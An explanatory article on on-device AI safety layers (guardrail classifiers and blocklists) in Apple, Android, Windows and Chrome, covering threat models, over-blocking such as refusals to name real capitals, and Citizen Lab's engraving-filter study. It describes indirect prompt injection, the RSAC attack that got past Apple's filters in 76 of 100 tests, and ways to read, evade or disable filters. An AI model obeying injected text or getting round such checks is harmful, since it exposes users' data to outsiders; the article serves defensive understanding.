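# On-device guardrail classifiers and blocklists: how they work and how far they resist bypass

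## How safety layers outside the model work on phones and PCs

An on-device model is a generative AI model that runs on the user's phone or PC instead of a company's servers. The device stores the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Apple, Google and Microsoft all offer such models as part of an operating system or a browser, mostly for modest jobs like summarizing an article or correcting the grammar of a message. These models usually have a safety layer, which is any check on the model's input or output that sits outside the weights. Such checks include guardrail classifiers and blocklists, both of which Apple uses. A guardrail classifier is a separate model that labels a prompt or a response as allowed or not. A blocklist is a list of words, phrases or patterns that triggers a refusal, a removal or a replacement.

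On-device models are small. Apple's 2025 model had about 3 billion parameters, or weights, compared with hundreds of billions in a popular server model, according to Apple's developer talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025). Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), describes compressing most of the weights to 2 bits each. At that size, 3 billion weights take up roughly three quarters of a gigabyte. A model this small has limited knowledge and reasoning. In the talk, presenters asked it for bagel flavors, and it described a plain bagel as covered in toppings. Apple tells developers not to use the model as a calculator, a programmer or a source of facts.

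Companies accept this because running a model locally has advantages over using a server. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, part of its Android developer documentation, lists three: data stays on the device, features work without a reliable connection, and requests add no server costs. A local model also avoids network delays, though its speed depends on the hardware. Microsoft's transparency note on Phi Silica, the local model in Windows, also cites workplaces where privacy or data-sovereignty rules forbid cloud services.

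Keeping prompts private also means that the safety layer has to run on the device with the model, because a vendor that never receives a prompt cannot screen it on its own machines. Microsoft states that neither it nor any third party receives prompts or outputs while Phi Silica is running. Zhang and Couque (2024) explain in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* that Android's local AI service keeps no record of prompts or outputs.

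### Safety tuning and safety layers

Safety tuning changes the model's weights before it ships, training the model itself to decline harmful requests or soften its responses to them. Apple's *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* describes the usual sequence. The model first learns to imitate good example responses, then goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people prefer. During this later training, Apple aligns the model for safety in several languages. It then includes safety data when training adapters, small sets of added weights that fit the general model to a particular feature. Zhang and Couque describe a similar approach for Gemini Nano, Google's on-device model. Google trains the base model with safety in mind and, where an app needs its own adapter, mixes in safety data specific to that app so that the extra training does not weaken what the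 model has already learned.

A guardrail classifier takes a piece of text and outputs a label rather than a reply. Ordinary program code then uses the label to determine what happens next.

Safety tuning and a safety layer can stop the same request, but the app receives different results. A tuned model usually writes its refusal as a sentence, which may be hard for an app to distinguish from any other answer, whereas a safety layer returns an error that the app's code can recognize. They also differ in how quickly a vendor can repair them. Fixing a new risk in the weights requires a new version of the model, and in the meantime Apple may add terms to what it calls an overrides list, for special handling. If someone copies the weights into another program, the safety tuning goes with them, but the guardrail classifier does not. Safety tuning can also still apply when the guardrails are relaxed.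 In the developer forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, an Apple employee warned that the model may still refuse some requests under a more permissive setting.

### One request, from prompt to answer

Apps use Apple's on-device model through the Foundation Models framework, a programming interface introduced in 2025. Apple's example of a diary app can be used to trace a request from start to finish.

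The app starts a session by giving the model instructions that the developer wrote and the user normally never sees. In this example, the developer instructs the model to help people write diary entries by asking about their day. The user then types a prompt complaining that today was rough. The app may also offer the model tools, which are functions the model can call and the app runs, such as a search through last week's entries.

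Before the model answers, Apple's guardrails check its input, which includes instructions, prompts and tool calls, and block any that contain harmful content. Checking tool calls is sensible because a tool can bring in text that neither the developer nor the user wrote.

If the input passes, the model writes its reply, restrained only by its safety tuning and the developer's instructions. Apple trained the model to obey instructions over prompts, so a developer can add a line telling it to meet gloomy entries with empathy, and the model will generally follow that line whatever the user types. Apple's presenters call this useful but "not bulletproof". Their firmest advice is to keep user text out of the instructions entirely, because user text placed there would have the developer's authority over the model.

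The guardrails then check the reply. This output check uses the text the model wrote, so it doesn't have to predict the reply from the request, as an input check does. Apple says the output check can stop harmful output even when someone has crafted the prompt to get past the input check. It can also catch a bad answer to an ordinary question.

The app receives either the answer or an error. In the 2025 forum thread *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, Ziqiao Chen of Apple's developer relations staff explained that the error means the system has judged that the prompt might contain sensitive or unsafe content. The error does not identify the offending words, and developers in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* complained that they had to guess. The app has to decide what to show the user. Apple suggests that a feature the user didn't ask for should show nothing,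 while a feature the user is waiting on should explain that it cannot process the request or offer an alternative. Image Playground, Apple's picture generator, lets people undo the prompt that caused the problem.

Android's error codes follow the same path. Google's *GenAiException.ErrorCode* has one code for a request that fails a policy check, another for when the model cannot respond because the request failed one, and a third for a finished response that fails one. Many apps show the response as the model produces it, so a response may fail the output check after the user has already read part of it. Google advises developers to consider removing all of the partial response from the screen when that happens.

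In October 2026, a developer reported on Apple's *Foundation Models* forum that the framework had refused a request to extract facts in a structured format from Wikipedia articles about shipwrecks, including the SS Thistlegorm. The request went to Apple's larger server model, which apps reach through the same framework. The error concerned the streamed response, and the developer attributed it to the output filter. If that account is right, the output check alone caused a wrong block, which is when the safety layer stops a harmless request or response. The opposite error is a miss, when the safety layer lets a harmful one through.

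### Layers with holes in them

Apple compares its safety layers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where a problem gets through only if the holes in all the slices line up. The built-in guardrails are the bottom slice. The developer adds safety instructions on top of these, then control over how user text enters the prompt, and finally any protections the app itself needs.

An app that controls user text more tightly is safer but gives the user less freedom. It can pass on whatever the user types, which suits a chatbot but carries the most risk. It can insert the user's words into a prompt written by the developer. Or it can offer a fixed menu of prompts, which gives the developer complete control but leaves the user with very little freedom.

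How much the safety layers achieve together depends on whether they fail on the same things. Suppose the input check and the output check each miss one harmful exchange in ten. If their misses are independent, one exchange in a hundred gets past both, but if they fail on the same slang or the same language, the figure stays close to one in ten. There is some reason to expect overlap, because Apple works from a single safety taxonomy, which had 6 categories and 58 subcategories in 2025 according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. A kind of harm missing from that taxonomy may get past the training and both checks. The developer's own layer is valuable partly because someone else made it, with a different list of harms in mind.

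Only the app's own safety layer can take account of what the app is for. Apple gives the example of a recipe generator, which may suggest nuts to someone with an allergy. A general-purpose guardrail has no reason to block nuts, so the app needs an allergy warning or a dietary setting. For a trivia game that should avoid controversial subjects, Apple suggests extra instructions or a list of denied keywords, and a purpose-trained classifier for developers with the skills to build one.

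The technical report claims only "a base level of safety" for the built-in guardrails, and Apple's presenters tell developers, "you are still responsible for the experience in your app". Google makes Android developers "solely responsible" for the safety of their apps. These statements protect the vendors, but they also fairly describe what a filter can do without information about the app.

### What Android, Windows and Chrome supply

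On Android, apps reach Gemini Nano through AICore, a system service that holds one copy of the model for all of them. Zhang and Couque describe safety filters that check both the prompt and the result before the app receives anything, and Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation still lists this filtering as a built-in feature of AICore. Zhang and Couque add that the filters work "without any loss in quality". That claim seems too strong, because any filter that judges meaning will sometimes block harmless text, which users experience as a loss of quality.

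Windows gives developers finer control. Its local AI functions moderate prompts and responses by default in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft rates content by severity, and developers can set the maximum severity allowed in each category, separately for prompts and responses. The default setting, medium, allows content rated 0 to 3, while low allows only 0 to 1. Microsoft says the high setting is unavailable because content rated 3 and above is already blocked. Its documentation is therefore inconsistent about whether level 3 content is allowed, and developers who care about borderline content will have to test it.

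Microsoft acknowledges in its transparency note that Phi Silica may be open to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions) and that the filters "mitigate but do not eliminate" the risk. It recommends stricter settings for apps that minors use, a way for users to report bad output, and a switch that can turn the feature off quickly. Phi Silica originally required a PC with a dedicated AI chip, but Microsoft has since extended it to ordinary PCs with a suitable graphics processor.

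Chrome downloads Gemini Nano to desktop computers the first time a site or extension needs it. *The Prompt API* (2025), Google's developer guide to sending the model free-form requests, lists support for extensions from Chrome 138 and for web pages from Chrome 148. In it, Google asks developers to acknowledge a policy on prohibited uses but describes no separate check on input or output. Chrome may well run one internally, but the guide gives web developers no basis for relying on it.

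People can also download a model's weights and run them in open software, with no platform vendor involved. This setup may include only the weights and a program to run them. The weights retain any safety tuning by the model's makers, but there is no separate safety layer unless somebody builds one. Microsoft tells Windows developers who choose their own model, including an open-source one, to learn its safety limitations, test it and use content safety filters.

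A safety layer covers only the requests that pass through it, and since June 2026 this has mattered inside Apple's framework too. *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) announced that nearly any language model, local or on a server, can now replace Apple's own. Apple's documentation for *SystemLanguageModel*, its built-in model, lists the guardrails as part of that model, so a developer who swaps in another should not assume that the checks come too. One contributor to *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* was already considering a downloaded model as a fallback for when Apple's guardrails blocked a journal entry.

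### Apple's models and guardrails in late 2026

In June 2026 Apple announced its third generation of models, built in collaboration with Google, two of which run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and succeeds the 2025 model. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, far more than Apple wants to hold in a phone's working memory, so they stay in flash storage. For each prompt, a small part of the network selects which groups of weights, called experts, to load alongside a core that is always active, and updates the selection periodically as the model writes. The model uses 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time, depending on the task. It runs only on Apple's most capable chips.

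An app maker therefore has to deal with more than one model. Apple now lets apps check which variant is running, and it lists three successive versions of the system model, for releases 26.0 to 26.3, 26.4 and 27.0 of its operating systems. Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, a developer change log, also lists guardrail improvements in February 2026 that make wrong blocks less likely, and Apple promised further refinement in iOS 27. These changes arrive when the user updates the phone, whether or not the app maker is ready, so a safety test from early 2026 covers a system that many users no longer have.

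Guardrails also vary by language. In 2025 Apple added language-specific training data to its guardrail models while keeping a multilingual adapter. By June 2026 it described "language-specific guardrail models", which work alongside multilingual safety tuning and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output) that native speakers help to refine. Apple staff in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* confirmed that a device's locale, its language and region setting, influences the guardrails, so an app that behaves well in American English still needs testing in other locales, such as Mexican Spanish. They also asked developers to include the locale when they report a wrong block.

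## Deciding whom an on-device filter has to stop

Whether a filter works depends on whom it has to stop. A phone that blurs violent pictures may reliably protect a child from them, even though an adult with full control of the same phone could turn the blurring off.

One way to sort these people is by intent. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of AI experts in San Francisco, distinguishes intentional harm, unintentional harm, and harm from deploying an immature or misunderstood system. It adds that a user's intent is hard to discern and may shift, so the user's ability matters too. Ability is the more practical guide for a filter designer, who can usually work out what a user controls but can rarely tell from the text of a request why the user typed it.

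### Five people and what they control

The easiest user to protect is one who meets harmful output by accident, such as someone who asks for a bedtime story and gets something disturbing, or describes a bad week and gets careless advice. These users aren't trying to bypass the filter, so a local check can protect them, apart from its normal misses. The larger practical problem for them is an overly strict filter, which mostly inconveniences people with no harmful purpose. A developer in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* found that a 2025 test version of Apple's system would not name the capitals of France and several other real countries, but answered the same question about Gondor and Westeros. The developer guessed that real country names set off a guardrail against political topics, and the next version fixed the problem.

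A user who deliberately words requests to get past the filter also controls only the prompt, but can try again after every error. If a filter misses 5% of a certain kind of harmful request, and each new wording has an independent chance of getting through, someone who tries 50 wordings has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. A filter that catches one wording will probably catch similar ones, which lowers the chance of success, but people also learn from their failures, which raises it. The harm comes from the content itself, such as a threatening message, and may fall on someone other than the user.

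A local check can slow this user down and deter the mildly curious. Checking the output as well as the input makes bypass harder, since the user controls the model's output only indirectly. But there are many ways to express the same idea, and a filter strict enough to catch them all would also block much harmless text.

An outsider can reach the model without touching the device, by placing text in an email, web page or shared document that the model later reads. Sullivan (2026) explains in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that this text can arrive in the same stream as the user's instructions, and that the software may treat it as a command. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Encryption doesn't prevent it, because the assistant already has permission to read the data. Sullivan cites the programmer Simon Willison, who uses the term "lethal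 trifecta" for an assistant's ability to read private data, take in untrusted content and send information out, which together let a stranger trick it into handing over the data.

The outsider controls only that text and may get just one chance with each victim, but can practice beforehand on their own phone with the same filter. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports that attacker-directed output got past Apple's filters and the local model's own restraints in 76 of 100 tests, before Apple updated its systems. A filter for harmful content is also poorly suited to this problem because an instruction to forward a hotel confirmation number, for example, contains nothing violent or hateful.

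The outsider cannot switch off the local check but may well get text past it, so the assistant's access to files and apps also matters. Apple has been tightening that access on the Mac. Mynavi News' *Apple、AIエージェント対応を強化 Siriの機能拡充とMacの権限管理見直し* (2026) reports that a test version of macOS 27.3 steers users toward granting apps access to specific folders and other specific apps, and can ask for permission each time. Existing permissions stay in force. AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026) reports that Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, wants Siri to offer more independent tools, but only once Apple is sure that users understand the risks.

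An app maker has more control than any of these people because it writes the instructions, supplies the tools, chooses the model and can relax some of the guardrails. In Apple's *Coding Intelligence, Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026), engineers confirmed that Apple's guardrails apply only to its own models, so a local check restrains an app maker only while the app uses it.

Apple relies on contracts for much of the rest. Its terms, as listed in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*, require app makers to "maintain reasonable guardrails" in support of its rules on acceptable use. In its agreement for enterprise developers, Apple (2025) defines an adapter as something that fine-tunes the model for a purpose those rules permit. These terms give Apple grounds to act against an app maker who ignores them. They help less when a well-meaning app maker ships, say, a health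 assistant without finding out what the model gets wrong.

The device owner, meaning the person with full administrative control, can change any software on the machine, including the classifier and the code that acts on its label, or run the model without either. A more accurate classifier would not prevent this. Locked hardware, encryption and signing can make bypass much harder, and many phones do not give their buyers full administrative control. But a local check cannot, in principle, stop someone who has that control.

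| Person | What they control | Harm at stake | Can a local check hold in principle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who meets harmful output by accident | An ordinary prompt | Distress or bad advice | Yes, apart from normal misses |
| User who words requests to get past the filter | The prompt, with repeated attempts | Harmful content, which may affect other people | Partly; it adds effort but cannot catch every wording |
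| Outsider whose text reaches the model | The text, which they can test on their own device | Leaked data or unwanted actions | Partly; they cannot switch it off but may get text past it |
| App maker | Instructions, tools, choice of model and some guardrail settings | Unsafe features or misuse of personal data | Only while the app uses it |
| Device owner | All the software on the device | Harmful content, which may affect other people | No |

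### Who controls the computer that runs the check

When a model runs on a server, the company that wants the filter also controls the computer that runs it. Users can send requests and receive answers, but they cannot directly open the filter's files or skip the check. An on-device filter, however, may run on a computer owned by the person it has to stop.

The server's operator can also watch for repeated attempts and respond to them. Apple reserves the right, in its usage terms for Apple Intelligence, to investigate violations and to suspend or end a person's access. It may judge unreasonable use by volume, frequency and patterns of use, among other things, which are much easier to observe when requests pass through the company's own machines. The Apple news site 9to5Mac lists several features that rely on server models and may face usage limits, including Siri AI and Image Playground. Keeping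 prompts on the device protects the user's privacy, but it also leaves the vendor without a comparable record of, for example, 50 failed attempts.

Repairing a filter also takes longer on devices, because the change has to reach each one, whereas an operator can change a server's filter once for everybody. If one device owner publishes a way to remove a local filter, others may be able to copy it without understanding how it works.

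Clever wording can still get past a server's filter, because the filter will sometimes misclassify harmful text as harmless. The operator's advantage is that they control whether the check runs and can see what people send.

### Reading, evading and disabling a filter

People use "bypass" to mean reading, evading, or disabling a filter. Reading a filter means learning what it contains, such as the terms on a blocklist. Evading it means wording content so that the filter misses it. Disabling it means stopping the filter from running or making the app ignore its result.

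A person can bypass, inspect or change a filter without being able to do the other two. 9to5Mac's *Researchers detail how a prompt injection attack bypassed Apple Intelligence protections* notes that the RSAC researchers succeeded without being certain how part of Apple's filtering worked, because Apple does not disclose the details. A device owner might disable a filter without looking inside it. Someone else might read an entire blocklist but have no way to change it on another person's phone.

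Being able to read a filter makes it easier to evade, especially if it is a blocklist, which shows exactly which terms trigger it. A classifier's weights are numbers that don't readily show what it will flag, but someone with a copy can test it privately as often as they like.

An outsider who can evade a filter may do more damage than a device owner who disables it. Evasion may work for only a few wordings, but the outsider can send those to thousands of people. Disabling the filter removes all of its protection, but only on devices where someone has the necessary control. If researchers publish a vendor's blocklist, the vendor may be embarrassed, but publication alone does not establish how much harmful text the filter misses.

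Disabling the filter also leaves the model's safety tuning in place. In a thread on Apple's *Foundation Models* forum, a developer testing health prompts on iOS 27 reported refusals from the model itself, with no error from the separate guardrail. Anyone investigating a reported bypass should therefore find out which layer failed. Encrypting the filter may help prevent people from reading it, and signing it may help prevent them from altering it, but neither makes it better at classifying unfamiliar wording.

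### When the owner is a parent, or the user wants the filter

A local check is much stronger on a child's phone because a parent controls the settings, although the child may still try different wordings or websites. Apple (2026) announced that parents would be able to require approval before a child opens a new website in Safari, alongside existing controls on apps and contacts. Parents can also receive an alert when someone enters the Screen Time passcode on the child's device. This helps because a child who learns the passcode gains some of the parent's control, which a better filter would not prevent.

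This protection also depends on the parent setting up the account with the right age, and on apps using it. Apple lets developers request a child's age range, without learning the child's birthday, so they can adjust what their app offers. If a developer doesn't request the age range, the app may still treat a 12-year-old as an adult.

Some filters protect users from content that other people send. Apple's Communication Safety feature blurs nudity it detects in Messages and FaceTime calls, and is on by default for users under 18. In June 2026 Apple said the feature would also cover gore and violence in shared images and videos. Someone who doesn't want to see unsolicited nude pictures has no reason to defeat a filter that blurs them. The filter has to stop the sender, who controls the picture but not the recipient's phone. Giving the device owner full control over the filter does no harm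 in this case, and lets them choose how strict it is.

If a teenager wants to see the picture, the same classifier now has to restrain its own user, and how well it does so depends partly on who can change the settings. Good results in tests on unwanted images would be little evidence that a determined teenager couldn't change those settings.

### Does bypass matter if unfiltered models are free?

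Some people doubt that bypassing a built-in filter matters much, because anyone can download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and run it without a filter. François and colleagues quote a similar argument from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that attackers often obtain security tools even when nobody publishes them. They also cite figures on the supply of models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which had 1.57 million generative model repositories in November 2024, up from 160,000 in January 2023.

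A device owner who only wants unfiltered text gains little by defeating the safety layer around a 3-billion-parameter model if a more capable model is available to download. A vendor may still want to prevent this to protect its reputation or follow its own rules, but doing so is unlikely to keep much dangerous information from that person.

The argument weakens somewhat as built-in models improve. In Apple's tests, human graders preferred the 2026 version of its smaller on-device model on 45.6% of text prompts and the 2025 version on 23.3%. Apple also reports better image understanding. But bypass adds a new danger only if the built-in model can do something harmful that downloadable models on similar hardware cannot, and Apple's tests don't show this because they compare its models only with each other. Apple's 20-billion-parameter model may eventually have such an ability on some phones,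 since Apple designed it around its own chips.

A stronger objection is that people have to find, install and run a downloaded model, while a built-in one is already there. Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, notes that enabling the new Siri combines it with Spotlight, the phone's search feature, so the gesture people used to search for an app or contact now also invokes Siri. Many people will use a model this way without deciding to try one. Even a small extra effort will keep some children and casual users from looking for an unfiltered alternative, so the built-in filter still affects what they see. Building a model into the phone also increases the number of potential victims. When the vulnerability was discovered, RSAC estimated that 100,000 to 1 million people had vulnerable apps on their Apple devices.

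The best reply is that a downloaded model with no access to someone's messages or apps is a very different system from an assistant that can search those messages and act in those apps. François and colleagues argue that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model. Apple (2026) says that Siri AI can find information in a user's messages, emails and photos, and take actions across apps. It uses both local and server models, so local filters are only part of its protection. In November 2026, Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* reported that Apple had released a preview that lets developers build more actions for Siri, with App Store submissions planned for the spring.

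An outsider who wants to steal someone's email needs to influence the assistant that already has access to the victim's inbox. An unfiltered model on the outsider's own computer doesn't have that access, so the supply of free models doesn't reduce the risk. Each new app or action the assistant can use may increase it.

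## Writing a blocklist, and what Apple's published lists showed

A blocklist is the simplest part of a safety layer. A program checks the text for matches to the list and takes an action the developer chose in advance, without estimating what the text means. This makes a blocklist fast and predictable, but it also causes most of its mistakes.

### What a rule contains

A blocklist rule specifies what text to look for and what to do when it is found. The text may be given as an exact term, such as a slur, or as a pattern that matches a set of related strings. Developers usually write patterns as regular expressions, a compact notation for describing text. For example, "colou?r" matches both "color" and "colour" because the question mark makes the "u" optional. A pattern can also ignore capitalization or match only whole words.

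The second part of a rule is its action, which can reject the whole request or response, remove the matching words and let the rest through, or replace them with something else. Rejection is the crudest action, but the user can tell that something happened. Removal and replacement keep the feature working but can change a text without anyone noticing. In the early 2000s, Yahoo's email service replaced "eval", a command that malicious code can use, with "review", which turned "medieval" into "medireview" in people's emails.

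Some rules require two terms to appear together. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI in a model's training data affects the model, describes a blocklist that includes such rules. Terms such as "HAL 9000" flag a document on their own, but terms such as "extinction" count only if the document also contains a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot". An article about the extinction of the dinosaurs therefore passes unless it also mentions a robot.

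The second condition makes a rule narrower, but somebody still has to decide which terms need one. Any of the study's 151 general AI terms is enough on its own to flag a document. One of them is "transformer", which is also a piece of electrical equipment, so the rule may well flag articles about power stations. Losing a few of those does little harm to a huge collection of training documents, but the same mistake on a phone would block a user's request.

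### Why developers keep lists beside classifiers

Developers can change a blocklist quickly. If users discover that a model treats an obscure insult as a compliment, a developer can add the insult to the list that afternoon and send out a file of a few kilobytes. Fixing a classifier takes longer because it means collecting examples, retraining the classifier and checking that it still handles everything else.

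A list also gives the same result every time. If a user complains about a blocked word, the developer can find the rule responsible and change it without affecting the others. A classifier blocks content that scores above a chosen threshold, and a small change in wording can push the score across it for reasons that are hard to explain.

Blocklists need very little computation, which matters on a phone. In 1975 Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published a method that looks for every term on a list in a single pass through the text, so checking 10,000 exact terms takes little longer than checking 10. Complicated patterns take longer to check, but still need far less computation than a neural network. Lists also take up little storage. At an average of 20 bytes per term, 10,000 terms need 200 kilobytes, compared with roughly 750 megabytes for the weights of Apple's 2025 on-device model.

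A company may want to be certain that a few specific strings, such as a slur, never reach the screen. An output rule can guarantee this for an exact string as long as the check runs, while a classifier can only make the string unlikely to appear.

### One harmless word, four rules

Apple's engraving service shows how much depends on the details of a rule. Apple's online store lets customers engrave short messages on products such as iPads and AirTags, and it checks those messages against a blocklist. *Engrave Danger* (2021), a study by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates internet censorship, reconstructed many of the rules from the outside. Apple blocked "POO", among other terms, in every region the group tested.

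The researchers found that Apple's rules could match a term in four ways, depending on whether other letters were allowed before it, after it, on both sides or on neither. The table applies each kind of rule to "POO" and to five longer words.

| Engraving | Match anywhere | Match at the start of a word | Match at the end of a word | Match the whole word only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POO | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
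| SPOON | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| SHAMPOO | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| POOL | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| POOR | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| POOHEAD | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |

The broadest rule catches the childish insult in the last row, but it also blocks four innocent words, one of them very common. The narrowest rule allows all four but misses the insult. To catch it, a developer can add POOHEAD as a separate term, then POOFACE, and so on for each new variant, or keep the broad rule and list exceptions, which would have to include poodles, harpoons and spools.

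The action affects how much damage a bad rule does. In an app that writes bedtime stories, the broad rule would block a whole story over the word "spoon" if the action is to reject. If it is to remove, the story would still appear, but with "spoon" cut to "sn" and "shampoo" to "sham". Programmers call these false matches inside harmless words the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains a profanity.

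### What word boundaries don't fix

Matching whole words can miss alternative spellings, so filters often treat similar characters as equivalent. Apple's engraving filter treated a zero as a letter O, so one rule for "POO" covered four spellings. It also allowed for missing and repeated letters, which could block harmless words. A Twitter user reported that the store had refused to engrave "banner", and Citizen Lab traced the refusal to a rule against a racial slur. If the filter ignores one E and accepts a double N, the slur matches "banner".

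Names are hard to block precisely because many people share them. John Howard, Australia's prime minister from 1996 to 2007, shared his name with a well-known television actor, so a rule meant for one would also have applied to the other. In mainland China, Apple's engraving filter blocked ten full names with the surname Zhang, most of them with no clear political significance, so people with those names could not have them engraved on their own iPads. Developers have reported that Apple's newer guardrails also block names, including those of countries.

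Many ordinary words also have a second meaning that a developer may want to block. The engraving filter for mainland China rejected a Chinese word for "hybrid", which can be an insult but is also the normal agricultural term for crops such as hybrid rice. English words about death have the same problem, because "execute" can also mean to run a file and "pass on" can mean to relay a message. A list cannot distinguish these uses unless someone writes a longer rule for each one, and at some point it becomes easier to train a classifier.

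New slang causes the opposite error, because a list misses each new word until somebody adds it. People who post on TikTok and YouTube have invented substitutes for words about death and sex because they believe the platforms demote videos containing the originals. By the time somebody adds a substitute to the list, it may be part of everyday speech, as some already are among teenagers. A rule against it will then also catch people who are discussing suicide seriously or asking for help.

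Lists also work less well in languages whose words change form a lot. The Finnish for "hand" is "käsi", but "in the hand" is "kädessä" and "into the hand" is "käteen". A rule that matches "käsi" followed by any ending misses both. Shortening the rule to "kä" would catch them, but it would also match unrelated words such as "käki" (cuckoo) and "kävellä" (to walk). Developers can reduce each word to its dictionary form before matching, but this requires separate software for each language and loses some of the simplicity of a list.

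Chinese has few word endings, but it doesn't put spaces between words, so a filter cannot easily detect where a word stops. The Chinese rules that Citizen Lab gives as examples match anywhere in a text. One of them, for unexplained reasons, blocked 有鬼 ("there are ghosts"). The same two characters appear in 没有鬼 ("there are no ghosts"), so the rule would block that phrase too.

### What Citizen Lab found in Apple's engraving filters

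Citizen Lab ran its tests in May and June 2021, four years before anyone published the lists for Apple's generative models. It had already collected 505,902 terms from the blocklists of Chinese apps and from open-source projects. It submitted these terms to Apple's store in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Japan, Canada and the United States. Whenever the store rejected a message, the researchers' software shortened it step by step to find the part responsible.

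The researchers found 1,105 rules, of which 1,045 applied in mainland China. In every region, the largest group covered sex, profanity, and illicit goods and services. But 458 of the mainland rules were political and covered terms such as "human rights", the names of dissidents, and news organizations. Apple also applied 174 of those political rules in Hong Kong and 29 in Taiwan. They found no political rules in the other three regions.

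These figures are minimums. Apple ran the filter on its own servers, so Citizen Lab could only find its rules by testing terms, and most of the terms it tested were Chinese. It may have missed rules in English. Still, if Apple had been blocking American or Canadian politics on a similar scale, customers would probably have noticed, and Citizen Lab knew of no such reports.

The researchers found that Apple's mainland list shared long runs of terms with older lists from other Chinese products, which suggests that some of Apple's rules came from those lists. They compared the odds of such an overlap to rolling 50 dice and getting 50 sixes. That overstates the case a little, since two companies worried about the same government will choose many of the same words. Better evidence comes from entries that Apple had no reason of its own to keep off an iPad. These included the address of a pop singer's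 fan forum that had been offline since 2005, and several obscene complaints about the customer service staff of an online game.

The rules for Hong Kong and Taiwan appear to be cut-down versions of the mainland list. Every Chinese-language rule in Taiwan also applied in Hong Kong, and every one in Hong Kong also applied on the mainland. Some used simplified characters that Apple would not engrave in Hong Kong or Taiwan anyway, so they were probably left over from the mainland list.

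Something similar but less serious happened in Canada, where Apple applied its American English, British English and French lists together. Only the French list included "Nazi", so Apple blocked the word in Canada but allowed it in the United States. It seems unlikely that anyone at Apple decided this on the merits.

The BBC's *Apple censors engraving service, report claims* quotes Apple as saying that its systems "ensure local laws and customs are respected". But Citizen Lab could find no legal basis for the political rules in Taiwan. *Engrave Condition*, a summary from the Munk School, which houses Citizen Lab, reports that Apple also said its rules were largely curated by hand and that no third parties or government agencies were involved. Both claims could be true if an employee assembled the list by hand from material that was already circulating, perhaps without thinking about each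 entry.

Citizen Lab's *Engrave Condition* (2022), which repeated the first study's tests about six months later, found that Apple had removed the Chinese political rules in Taiwan but still applied broad political filtering in Hong Kong.

### Apple's overrides list and its publication in 2025

Apple also uses blocklists for the generative features on its devices. One of them, the overrides list, is a stopgap for newly found risks. In an example from *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, a slur in a prompt may trigger a warning in the writing tools, which proofread and rewrite text, or prevent the phone from generating a Genmoji (a custom emoji made from a description).

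The difference between the two responses is sensible, because someone using the writing tools on a complaint about racist abuse may need to quote the slur, while few people have a good reason to want a cartoon of one. Because the responses differ, readers can tell little about a listed term's effect without knowing which feature the list belongs to and what action the rule takes.

Apple stored filter rules for its generative models in encrypted files on its devices. In early July 2025, a developer decrypted the files and published their contents. The encryption could only delay this, because a device that applies the rules must also be able to decrypt them. Apple released the technical report (Apple, 2025) on July 17. The report's description of the overrides list fits the published files closely enough that the two are probably the same, or at least overlap.

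The available accounts of the contents are forum discussions in which programmers picked out entries they found interesting, funny or alarming. These discussions are good evidence that certain kinds of entries exist, but they don't reliably indicate how common each kind is. Nobody in them counted the rules as Citizen Lab had.

Apple's published lists contained slurs, insults, many terms about death, and the names of well-known politicians from several countries, including current and former prime ministers. Some rules only corrected the capitalization of Apple's brand names. Others contained nonsense phrases, which Apple's engineers had probably added to test the filter without typing anything offensive.

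The terms about death, which drew a good deal of mockery, may have a reasonable explanation. One reader noticed that they belonged to a list for automatic summaries, such as those of notifications. If a relative writes to say that someone has died, showing the original message is much better than showing a cheerful one-line summary. The same reader found that the writing tools would still summarize a text about death on request, so the rule seems to have restricted automatic summaries without stopping people from writing about death.

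Another reader pointed out that the list omitted a popular online euphemism for dying, and concluded that the blocklist was for show. That criticism is weaker for a filter on automatic summaries than for one meant to stop people from discussing death, because a model summarizing a family message is likely to use ordinary words for death.

The politicians' names are harder to defend. A list of names is a poor way to stop an image generator from drawing a prime minister in handcuffs, or a summary from making a false claim about one, though a company may have good reasons to prevent both. Several of the politicians had already left office when the files appeared, and anyone who had become prominent since the last update would have been missing. One list misspelled the name it was supposed to catch. A voter who asks for a summary of an election article may also find that the feature doesn't work,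 without learning why.

A participant in the forum thread *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters* compared the American and Danish lists for suggested email replies. Both included terms such as "white people" and "illegal immigrant", and the Danish list was apparently just a translation of the American one. The participant would have expected a Danish list to reflect prejudices in Denmark, and inferred that Apple mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity in America.

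Two lists are not enough evidence for the inference about Apple's motives. An automatic reply that generalizes about a racial group would be embarrassing in any country, and translating an existing list is a natural place to start. But the reader had found a real weakness, which is that a translated list covers the insults that worry Americans and may leave out the ones Danes use. Apple says it uses native speakers and local experts when it adapts its safety work to new languages, but their influence was hard to see in this case. A similar problem arose in Hong Kong and Taiwan, where a list written for one place was also applied in another.

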